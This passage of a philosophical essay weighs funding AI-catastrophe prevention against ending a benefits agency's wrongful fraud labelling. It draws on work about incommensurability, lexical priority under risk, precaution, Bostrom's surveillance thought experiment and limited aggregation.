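The people responsible for assessing AI's effects on rights may not know how to do so. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop or use AI in areas such as asylum, policing and public benefits. Many considered data protection, and some considered discrimination, but they had little idea how to assess effects on other rights. They often relied on human oversight to prevent harm, which the agency considers insufficient by itself. A benefits agency that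 checks only for data breaches and unequal error rates could easily judge the system in Policy B acceptable without asking whether claimants can get anyone to listen to them.

The Act deals with catastrophe in a separate chapter on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers have to assess and reduce dangers such as a loss of human control or help with making biological weapons. The Act therefore never requires anyone to compare such a danger with the harm of being labelled a fraud, although regulators with too few staff may have to. Its timetable does now put the duties on catastrophe first. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses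 such as benefits.

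## Could the two be impossible to compare?

Officials can use break-even analysis to work out how bad the fraud label would have to be for Policy B to match Policy A. Some people will refuse to say whether it is that bad, because they think being regarded as a suspect by the state and running a slightly higher risk of death are too different for either policy to be better.

"Too different to compare" is ambiguous. It may mean that the two have no common unit, unlike the lengths of a table and a road, which can both be measured in metres. It may mean that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. Or it may mean that people ought not to compare them, even if they could. People who have shown only that there is no common unit often write as if they had also shown the other two claims.

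### When there is no common unit

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang who discussed Sen's torture case) imagines someone who could spend an annual bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures the value of both the car and the donation, but giving the money away may still be morally better. So two options can be incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common unit of value, and still be ranked.

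Chang also points out that for one thing to be better than another, it must be better in some respect. Policy A is better at preventing deaths, and Policy B is better at ending a wrong that the state itself commits. The respect that matters here is which policy the government has more reason to fund, and this respect may be no more than a list of everything relevant to the choice.

The lack of a unit causes more trouble when one option is a gamble. We can treat Policy A as a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving a billion people. Almost everyone would agree that saving them is better than ending the fraud label. If the policy makes no difference, ending the label would clearly have been better. Officials can therefore rank every possible result, but they can't rank the policies unless they know whether saving a billion people matters more than a million times as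 much as ending the label. That question is about amounts, so it makes no sense without at least a rough common measure.

Chang accepts that incommensurable values undermine expected-utility theory and cost-benefit analysis, but thinks this has limited importance because many thinkers already reject those methods for other reasons. The problem seems more important for AI catastrophe, where the case for any single policy usually depends on multiplying a small change in probability by an enormous loss.

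### A small improvement

Philosophers usually argue for missing rankings with the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that doesn't seem right either. With the two policies, the argument goes like this:

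1. Policy A, which averts 1,000 expected deaths, is neither better nor worse than Policy B.
2. A version of Policy A that averts 1,010 expected deaths is better than the original.
3. The improved version is still not better than Policy B.
4. So Policy A and Policy B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is also heavier than the other. Neither policy is better and they are not equal, so they are incomparable in the usual sense.

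Averting ten more expected deaths raises the break-even value of ending the label by only about seven hours of healthy life per claimant. Hardly anyone could judge the badness of a fraud label that precisely. This difficulty makes premise 3 tempting, but it also suggests that one policy may be better and officials just can't tell which. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz. As Ruth Chang explains it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, the argument for incomparability works best with very different options, which are also the ones people find hardest to judge correctly.

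Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a case in which it is hard to be wrong. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to insist that one of the drinks tastes better to her without her knowing it. Officials can more easily be wrong about how bad it is to be labelled a fraud, so their position is closer to that of a philosophy department's appointments committee in another of Chang's examples. The committee reads two candidates' work, consults experts, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the committee then has positive evidence that neither is better, and is not merely uncertain.

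Officials who had listened to claimants for months and studied the risk might reach the same position. Usually, though, "we don't know" would be the more honest answer, especially since nobody can measure how much Policy A lowers the risk.

### Incomparable, on a par, or vague?

Raz thinks that when neither option is better and they are not equal, nothing more can be said about how they compare. Chang thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their creativity is so different that it would also be odd to call them equally creative. She calls things "incomparable" only when none of the four relations holds between them.

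To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable, Chang introduces Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. She then imagines a long line of sculptors leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the next in one respect. Chang thinks so small a difference could never make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

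Chang's argument looks like the old argument that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. She denies that it has the same fault, but several philosophers have objected to it. John Broome thinks vagueness alone explains the hard cases. On his view, "better than" has borderline cases just as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that Policy A is better, and we don't need a fourth relation. The dispute may make little difference to an official choosing between the policies. Whether they are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case, neither is definitely better.

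### How much of the ranking is missing?

Talentlessi is also a problem for the claim that two kinds of value can never be compared. Chang calls an exceptionally fine instance of a value "notable" and an exceptionally poor one "nominal". A notable instance of one kind of creativity is better than a nominal instance of another, however different the two kinds are.

The same is true of deaths and relational wrongs. A policy that would prevent a near-certain catastrophe that would kill a billion people is plainly better than one that would stop an official from making one demeaning remark. (Someone who gives relational claims lexical priority would disagree, but would still think the policies can be ranked.) Freeing a nation of slaves is also plainly better than lowering one person's risk of death by one in a trillion. Governments choose between particular policies, so officials could rank many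 of them even if equal standing and human life were incomparable in the abstract. 3:AM Magazine reports Chang's view that a trivial instance of beauty may rank below a great instance of justice, even if nobody can compare justice with beauty in the abstract.

It is more plausible that there is a band of cases in the middle with no ranking. Suppose that reasonable people who have heard the claimants agree that the label is worse than losing about a week of healthy life (0.02 years) and not as bad as losing six months, but can't agree on anything narrower. If each death costs 40 years of life, the lower end of the band for 500,000 claimants is

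500,000 × 0.02 ÷ 40 = 250 expected deaths averted.

The upper end of the band is 6,250, the break-even figure for a loss of six months. Policy B is better if Policy A averts fewer than 250 expected deaths, and Policy A is better if it averts more than 6,250. The original 1,000 and the improved 1,010 are both inside the band, so the improvement doesn't settle which policy is better. If Policy A instead lowered the risk by one in ten thousand, it would avert 100,000 expected deaths, far above the band. These limits are invented, and real ones would be imprecise. But if there are limits at all, incomparability can keep Policy A from being better only while its expected effect is fairly small.

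### Choosing inside the band

If people may choose only an option that is at least as good as every other, they can't justify any choice inside the band. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a weaker rule from Sen, which allows people to choose any option as long as no other is better. Under Sen's rule, the government could fund either policy. Raz similarly thinks that reason narrows the options and people then simply choose among those left.

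Chang thinks that a choice between truly incomparable options can't be justified. But if the options are on a par, she thinks a person can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, she objects that Raz treats practical reasoning in general as if it were a more restricted field, such as law. That objection has less force here, since officials do work under rules about what they may consider.

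Commitment makes sense for someone who becomes a musician partly by devoting herself to music. It makes less sense for a ministry, because the officials who commit are mostly not the people who stay labelled or run the risk. If neither policy is better, claimants can reasonably ask why the officials' inclination should decide between them. One answer would be to give claimants and other citizens a say, which relational egalitarians already have reasons to want.

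Even inside the band, some choices may be mistakes. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises a puzzle about people who have no preference between two things and would still have none if one of them got slightly better. Suppose two offices, North and South, will toss a coin to decide which works on AI catastrophe and which on the fraud system. The government can fund only one office and must choose one before the toss. North is slightly more efficient at both jobs.

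| Office funded | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| North | Frees 505,000 claimants from the label | Averts 1,010 expected deaths |
| South | Averts 1,000 expected deaths | Frees 500,000 claimants from the label |

Funding North seems obviously right, because it has the same chance as South of doing each job and would do either one slightly better. But the government knows in advance that North's result won't be better than South's, because the two results are unranked whether the coin lands heads or tails. Hare says decision theorists must choose between these two lines of reasoning. He favors choosing the improved option, which here is North, but philosophers still disagree.

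Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, support him by looking at each consideration separately. Applied to the two offices, their reasoning favours North on everything the government cares about. On average, funding North averts 505 deaths and frees 252,500 claimants, while funding South averts 500 deaths and frees 250,000 claimants. This is persuasive, and it means officials who can't rank lives against standing should still reject a plan that is expected to do worse on both.

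Incomparability also creates a problem when a policy affects several people, and *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses this problem to argue that incomparability doesn't exist. In a simple version, losing the label and gaining a month of healthy life are unranked for each of two claimants. Under one scheme, a coin flip decides whether both lose the label or both gain the month, and each also gets an extra day of healthy life either way. Under a rival scheme, a coin flip decides which claimant loses the label and which gains the month, and there is no extra day. The first scheme gives each claimant better prospects, so it ought to be better. Yet none of its possible results seems better than any result of the rival scheme, because one claimant always gets something unranked against what they would have had under the rival scheme. If the two benefits are incomparable, we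 have to give up either the principle that improving everyone's prospects is an improvement or the principle that a better gamble must have at least one better possible result.

Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle about results, using an example about pay packages. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The other offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts could sensibly prefer the certain package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results. If this is right, Tarsney and colleagues have not ruled out incomparability, though they have shown that believing in it has a drawback.

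A series of choices can also go wrong even though each choice seems permissible. Chang imagines someone who swaps a hot cup of tea for a coffee that is incomparable with it, and then swaps the coffee for a slightly cooler tea. A government could similarly replace a policy that averts 1,010 expected deaths with Policy B, and a few years later replace Policy B with a policy that averts 1,000. Each swap is between unranked options, but the government ends up with a policy that averts ten fewer expected deaths than the first, and it could repeat the process.

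Broome replies that people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier choice. New ministers do this after most elections, but people would still lose some protection each time. A better safeguard would be for the government to refuse any new policy that is worse than one it has already given up. This would stop the return to 1,000. But if a similar choice comes up every year and officials always pick the catastrophe policy, the same claimants would still lose every time, even though no single decision need be unjustified.

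### Is it wrong to compare?

Some people object to the comparison itself. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The natural response is indignation, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues more broadly that different goods call for different ways of valuing them. People use a tool, admire a painting, respect a colleague and love a child. Putting a price on something suits things that people merely use but is the wrong response to a person's standing.

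In a later essay described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson imagines a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. The woman would ordinarily ask what she owes her mother and what she owes her friend, rather than which relationship is worth more. Anderson thinks that if ranking two goods overall serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. A government could similarly ask what it owes the claimants and what it owes people a catastrophe might kill. This is probably a better way to think about the choice, but a government that owes something to both groups and can pay for only one policy still has to decide which obligation is more pressing.

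Chang replies to Raz and Anderson that people who refuse to trade a friend for a dollar think friendship is "emphatically" better, so they don't think the two are incomparable. An official who says that no amount of money could make up for degrading someone has likewise put dignity above money. This supports Policy B over a tax cut, but it does much less to support Policy B over Policy A, because most people think that lives are beyond price too.

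The expressive objection is that a comparison can be insulting even if it is accurate. A minister who announced that ending the label was worth 29 days of healthy life per claimant would treat the claimants' standing as something the state may give up for a large enough benefit. On Hellman's account of demeaning treatment, putting a figure on only poor people's standing would be worse than putting one on everybody's. But governments already put values on risks of death, and those who would die in a catastrophe could make the same complaint. The objection therefore seems to bear more on how a government should explain its choice than on which policy it should fund.

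Psychologists have found that many people do react badly to such trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could either pay for a young boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. This is a "taboo trade-off", a choice between money and something people hold sacred. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. Weighing equal standing against lives is more like the choice between the boys, but putting a dollar figure on the label may make it look more like the choice involving money. The experiments are evidence of how people react, but not of whether the administrator was wrong to think about the money, which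 might have saved other patients.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to comparisons that include the distant future. She says that longtermists let the number of possible future people "drown out current moral problems". For instance, they rank AI above climate change because AI seems more likely to kill everyone, although climate change is already killing people. She also thinks their method can't detect the wrongs that movements against racism or sexism protest. Understanding those wrongs requires some knowledge of how institutions have treated a group, and longtermists add up well-being from an abstract viewpoint that leaves this history out.

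This is a serious charge against anyone who weighs 100 million expected future lives against a fraud label and considers the matter settled. It has less force against the basic version of Policy A, which protects living people, including the claimants. The history of poor relief helps explain why the label is degrading, but it doesn't determine how large a risk of mass death a government should accept to end the labelling.

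Other critics suspect the motives behind the comparison. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, argues that technology investors may promote distant dangers so that the public will tolerate the harm their products do now. It notes that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their funding from billionaires who are also building it. That is a good reason to check who produced a risk estimate, but the estimate could still be right. Kaspersen and Wallach also accept that preventing technology from destroying humanity may need more money.

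Refusing to compare the two policies also harms people, because if ministers simply renew last year's budget, whoever it left out remains unprotected. Ministers who can afford only one policy are like the piano competition judge in Chang's *Introduction*, who has to give somebody the prize even if the two finalists can't be compared. If ministers expect the kind of outrage that Tetlock found, they may prefer to decide without giving their reasons, which would make it harder for the claimants to challenge the decision.

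## Should relational claims always come before expected deaths?

Ministers would not have to weigh equal standing against lives if one always came first. On the strongest such view, no number of expected lives saved can justify a relational wrong. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Taken literally, Anderson's claim that almost nothing can justify dominating or demeaning people comes close to this view.

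Philosophers have more often claimed this priority for other duties than for relational ones. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, mentions Kant, who thought people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Anscombe's rule is close to a rule against labelling honest claimants as frauds. But arguments about lexical priority mostly concern rights and promises, so applying them to relational wrongs and AI takes some inference.

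### Committing a wrong and failing to end one

Putting relational wrongs first could mean that a government must never commit one, or that it must end all such wrongs before spending money on anything else. The second rule is far more demanding, as Huemer shows using Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If donors should always pursue such things first, all charitable money should go to art schools, because almost any student has some chance of producing a masterpiece. Similarly, a government that had to end every relational wrong first would keep hiring appeals staff and discrimination inspectors until they could prevent no more insults, and would probably never fund hospitals.

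Policy B mainly concerns a failure to end a wrong. If the benefits agency could simply switch off its fraud system, doing so would cost nothing and the government could also pay for Policy A. The money for Policy B must therefore be for something else, such as staff to check claims by hand so that honest people still get their payments on time.

The distinction is not clean here, because the government runs the system and wrongs another person whenever the system labels an honest claimant. Someone who thinks the state must never stigmatise people could reply that it should switch the system off today and accept more fraud. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't favour Policy B over Policy A, because once the system is off, the government can spend the money on preventing catastrophe, apart from whatever it loses to fraud. A ban on committing relational wrongs conflicts with preventing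 catastrophe only when the prevention itself wrongs somebody.

### Safety measures that dominate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described safety measures that might do this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use it, but a few would, even if it greatly harmed them, and those few could destroy civilisation. AI that let anybody design a deadly virus would present the same problem.

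Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes in unprecedented ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, states might need to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack and to enforce agreements among themselves.

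As an illustration, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. He also considers preventively locking people up if unreliable signs suggest a more than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once a few cities had been destroyed.

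Bostrom does not recommend any of this outright. He says surveillance could protect despots and leave unpopular people with nowhere to hide, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he counts the hypothesis as a reason for greater surveillance powers, and he worries that a state could not build the system in time if it waited for the danger to become obvious. He mentions the possibility of building it early and leaving it mostly unused.

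Leaving the surveillance system unused would not satisfy Pettit, who thinks that power can dominate people even if nobody exercises it. Bostrom also accepts that a system on standby would bring some of the dangers of one in use. A relational egalitarian might still tolerate some surveillance, because domination depends on whether the power is suitably checked. In Bostrom's sketch, software and human supervisors watch the surveillance officers. A relational egalitarian would probably also want courts where people wearing the surveillance tags could challenge the officers' actions, and would want ministers to wear the tags too.

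The imprisonment policy is much harder to accept. Anderson's exception for defence against violence covers stopping the plotter, but not locking up the hundred others. The state would be treating those people as likely mass murderers. If the unreliable signs included religion or nationality, the policy would also stigmatise whole groups.

A strict priority rule would forbid the policy even if each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, which is 10,000 deaths for every innocent prisoner. Most relational egalitarians would presumably hesitate to go that far, partly because they care about welfare and partly because someone who can destroy a city from his kitchen has unchecked power over his neighbours. Bostrom's example tests the priority view well because so many people would die. It is less useful as a guide to present policy, since nobody has shown that AI has put the world in this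 position or that surveillance on this scale would work.

### Huemer's problem of risk

Governments often don't know whether a safety measure will wrong anyone. Suppose a government wants to vet everyone who orders synthetic DNA, so that nobody can use AI to help make a virus. It thinks there is a 6% chance that the vetting will stigmatise scientists from one country. Someone who gives relational wrongs lexical priority has to say what the government should do about that 6% chance. Huemer finds three possible answers and argues that all are bad.

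If the rule forbade any chance of the wrong, however small, it would forbid almost every act, because almost every act has some chance of being almost any kind of wrong. A new benefits form, for example, might humiliate someone. If Anscombe's rule worked this way, no court could ever convict anybody, because there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent.

If the rule instead forbids only what is certain to be a wrong, it hardly ever applies. The government could vet the scientists even if the chance of stigmatising them was 99%, as long as the benefits were large enough.

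The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose it is 10%, so that a government may run a risk below 10% for a large enough benefit but must never run a higher one. The vetting is then permissible. Now suppose the government also wants to check everyone who rents a large amount of computing power, which carries an independent 6% chance of stigmatising another group. That is permissible too. But if the government does both, the chance that it commits at least one wrong is

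1 − (0.94 × 0.94) = 0.1164, or about 11.6%.

Together the two programmes exceed the threshold, so the government must not do both, although it may do either one whether or not it does the other. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that is defused if either of two wires is cut but explodes if both are. The DNA checks don't affect the computing checks in that way. Huemer notes that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made a similar argument in 2006.

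A defender of the threshold could say that the government must count all its risks together, so the first programme uses up most of the permitted 10%. This rule fails for an institution that makes many decisions, even if it seems sensible for two programmes. If each decision by a very careful benefits agency had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly branding someone a cheat, the total risk would pass 10% after 1,054 decisions, and the agency would have to close. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. He adds that if each person had to count only their own past risks, a juror who had already convicted somebody might need stronger evidence than another member of the same jury.

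Another defence is to apply the threshold to each person separately, so that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of being wronged. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule has the absurd result that the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the man.

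Relational egalitarians have one reply that is less available to others who believe in priority. Some relational wrongs are nearly certain from the start, because they consist in having a power rather than in the results of using it. If a government gave its police unlimited access to everyone's recordings, with no courts to restrain them, domination would be nearly certain. Huemer considers the general idea that people might sometimes be certain whether they are breaking a rule, and doubts that it rescues any widely held theory. It helps only a little here too, because most governments would set up some courts and inspectors, and nobody could be sure in advance that these would work. The problem of what to do about a 6% chance would then return.

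Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If a wrong has a large but finite weight W, a chance p of committing it has weight p × W. So if it would take 1,000 lives to justify stigmatising the scientists, it would take 60 lives to justify a 6% chance of doing so.

### Can priority survive if small risks don't count?

In *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach defends priority using two devices from decision theory. Martin Smith explains these devices and tries to improve them in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025).

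The first device scores each outcome with a pair of numbers. If relational wrongs come first, an outcome with one such wrong and no deaths scores (−1, 0), and an outcome with three deaths and no wrong scores (0, −3). Officials compare the first numbers and look at the second only if the first are equal. This is better than calling a wrong infinitely bad, because any chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so a 20% chance of the wrong would be no worse than a 1% chance. With pairs, the 20% chance scores (−0.2, 0), which is worse than the 1% chance's (−0.01, 0).

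Pairs don't solve the problem of risk. A 1-in-100-million chance of a wrong scores (−0.00000001, 0), which still ranks as worse than any number of deaths. Lee-Stronach's second device therefore lets people ignore risks below some very low threshold, which can vary with the stakes and the time available.

The difficulty with ignoring small risks is that the size of a risk depends on how someone describes it. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers, and a rule that lets us ignore any risk below one in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is one in a million, too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisonous pill is one in 10 million, so someone who lists the ten separately can ignore them all. If they also list every painkiller separately, they can ignore every possible result and have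 nothing left to base a decision on. A benefits agency could exploit this by reporting the tiny chance that it will mislabel each named claimant and leaving out the much larger chance that it will mislabel somebody.

Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely one. This ensures that at least one outcome always counts. But Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones a person may ignore.

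Smith decides which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip to the pharmacy, we want to know what went wrong. If someone picks a pill at random and it is poisonous, no special explanation is needed. So Smith lets the driver ignore the risk of a fatal accident, but doesn't let anyone ignore the risk of picking a poisonous pill. Treating each pill as a separate outcome makes no difference, since picking any one is as normal as picking any other. Probabilities still matter for the outcomes that aren't ignored.

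This fits some ideas about relational wrongs quite well. When a system that regularly makes mistakes accuses an honest claimant, the error needs no special explanation, so the agency can't ignore the risk. It could perhaps ignore the risk of a false accusation getting past two careful officials and a judge.

Smith's approach also seems to handle Huemer's two programmes. On Smith's account, "this or that goes wrong" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two possibilities. If each programme could wrong someone only in some very abnormal way, the government can ignore the two risks together as well as separately. But the same reasoning applies to a million decisions. It could then be almost certain that someone would be wronged, and the government could still ignore the risk because each particular mistake would be very abnormal. Smith acknowledges that his account can allow a highly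 probable outcome to be ignored, which he calls "troubling". He suggests setting a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

Smith's account can also be too strict. He says that nobody may hand over a pill to cure a headache even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous. If relational wrongs had this kind of priority over deaths, a health programme that saved a million lives would be impermissible if it humiliated one patient in a billion, chosen at random, and few people would accept that. Smith has shown that someone can believe in priority and still make consistent decisions about risk, but he says he isn't trying to show that anything deserves priority. The more serious difficulty is that putting relational wrongs first makes death the lesser consideration, whereas Smith's example puts lives before headaches.

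That difficulty is worse for a different defence, in *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019), which uses ordinary expected utility. As Smith explains it, each further headache counts for less than the one before, so their total never reaches the badness of a death. If we apply this to deaths, the first might count as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a relational wrong with a badness of 2 is worse than any number of deaths. Risk is no longer a problem, since one certain death outweighs any chance of the wrong below 50%. But the twenty-first death counts for less than a millionth of the first, and a catastrophe that kills a billion people is hardly worse than an accident that kills ten. Smith objects that this method values different people's well-being differently, and a relational egalitarian has more reason than most to reject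 that.

### Giving priority to avoiding catastrophe

Someone who cares most about catastrophe can use the same formal tools. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should act against a serious threat even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have modelled it with lexical priority in two papers, which Stefánsson summarises in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. The model scores each outcome on two measures. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the second covers everything else. In effect, a government chooses the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers other costs and benefits only if the probabilities are equal.

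On this rule, Policy A beats Policy B if it lowers the risk of catastrophe at all. A reduction of one in a trillion would be enough, although with a billion lives at stake it would prevent only a thousandth of an expected death. The government would also have to adopt the High-tech Panopticon if this made catastrophe even slightly less likely. And since almost any policy might have some tiny effect on the risk, the government would hardly ever consider equal standing.

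Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on practical grounds. When a decision is urgent and the probabilities are too vague for an ordinary calculation, a simple rule may work better than false precision. Stefánsson, who doubts that avoiding catastrophe really has absolute priority, accepts that the rule might sometimes do better in practice. But he shows how sensitive it can be to a single estimate. Suppose a government counts a pandemic as catastrophic if *x* patients need intensive care. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown the number will be at most *x* − 1, so the government can weigh the patients against the economy. Then an unreliable expert says the number will be *x*. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can now justify avoiding a lockdown. With AI, where experts' estimates of the chance of doom run from nearly zero to 99.99%, there will always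 be an expert whose estimate has this effect. Stefánsson argues that making the boundary vague doesn't help, because the government's ranking of its options may then be circular, or it may not be permitted to choose any of them.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, add a third measure for ethical catastrophes such as discrimination. In one of their cases, men who have sex with men are barred from giving blood because HIV is more common among them and tests miss very recent infections. They imagine three people who disagree about this. Anna thinks infecting a patient is the worse catastrophe, so she excludes the men if there is any chance of infection. Bob thinks discrimination is worse, so he lets them donate. Carmen thinks the two are comparable, so she needs to know how likely infection is and how bad the discrimination would be. Another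 case is closer to Bostrom's. In 2016 Nicolas Sarkozy, a former French president, cited the precautionary principle when he proposed detaining several hundred people whom the intelligence services considered dangerous. The justice minister replied that this would undermine the presumption of innocence.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne's model only works out what follows from each person's ranking, and they don't say who is right. A relational egalitarian therefore needs a reason to put equal standing first that supporters of precaution can't match. The best reason is probably that a government is more responsible for what it does than for what it fails to prevent. This counts against committing a relational wrong to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives much less support to funding Policy B instead of Policy A.

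### Constraints that give way

Threshold deontology is a compromise on which a government must not commit a relational wrong merely because the result would be somewhat better overall, but may do so when enough is at stake. For example, it would allow a state to imprison a hundred innocent people to save a million, but not to save a hundred and one. Any threshold between these numbers will be somewhat arbitrary, but many legal limits are too.

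The choice is harder when the deaths are only probable. The simplest method is to count expected deaths. Suppose that a surveillance scheme is permissible only if it saves at least 10,000 lives, and that the catastrophe would kill a billion people. A scheme that lowers the risk by one in a million prevents 1,000 expected deaths and is forbidden, while one that lowers it by ten in a million prevents 10,000 and is allowed. Nobody can measure a difference that small, yet under this method it decides whether the state may dominate its citizens. The officials who make the estimate may also be the ones who would gain the new powers.

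If future generations count, the prohibition may never apply. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, argues that longtermists can't rely on a rule against serious harm to protect people alive today, because an absolute rule would undermine longtermism and the trillions of possible future lives would always override a rule that yields to high stakes. Greaves and MacAskill offer sceptics a cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ expected future people, far below their main estimate. Even on that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 expected lives, ten times the 10,000 that the surveillance scheme has to save. A relational egalitarian who doesn't think we owe it to possible people to create them can leave them out. The scheme would then have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1.25 in a million to save 10,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive.

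A government could instead ignore expected deaths and require each proposal to lower the risk substantially, say by five percentage points. This would stop officials from justifying surveillance by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of deaths. But suppose that ten intrusive measures would each lower the risk by one point. The government could not adopt any of them alone, but it could adopt all ten as a package. This reverses the problem with the DNA and computing checks, and officials could exploit the rule by putting a measure they wanted into a larger bill.

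Whichever method a government uses, it should count only the lives that it could not save in a less dominating way. Bostrom himself mentions narrower measures against biological attacks, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. If these measures lowered the risk by nine in a million and universal surveillance lowered it by ten, surveillance would avert only 1,000 more expected deaths than the narrower measures, well short of 10,000.

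## Does it matter that each person's share of the risk is tiny?

Policy A averts 1,000 expected deaths, but it lowers any one person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by only a little over one in 10 million. The total comes from adding up these reductions for 8 billion people, and some philosophers deny that a government may always add up people's claims. If they are right, a claimant with a fraud label may have a stronger claim to help than anyone Policy A protects, even if relational claims have no lexical priority over lives. These philosophers have discussed AI catastrophe, but they compared its prevention to medical treatment or malaria nets, so applying their arguments to relational wrongs takes some inference.

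### Justifying a policy to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when, and because, the agent cannot justify it to others. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from the research group Rethink Priorities, retells his best-known example. Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, has touched exposed wires and is getting very painful shocks. The only way to free him is to turn off the machine, which would interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we must free him however many people are watching, because each viewer can complain only about missing ten minutes of football, and the viewers can't combine their complaints into a bigger one.

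Scanlon lets people object for reasons "tied to the well-being, claims, or status of individuals". The word "status" matters to relational egalitarians because it allows a claimant to object to a fraud label even when the label does not reduce her well-being.

Refusing ever to add up claims has odd results of its own. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that we could not then prefer sparing a million people one broken leg to sparing one person two. Limited aggregation is a compromise, on which many small claims may add up against a large one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Francis sets out the best-known version, by Alex Voorhoeve, roughly as follows:

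1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and a greater harm gives a stronger claim.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), it is not wrong to treat a large number of people with paraplegia instead of a dying man, but it would be wrong to save people's fingers instead, no matter how many.

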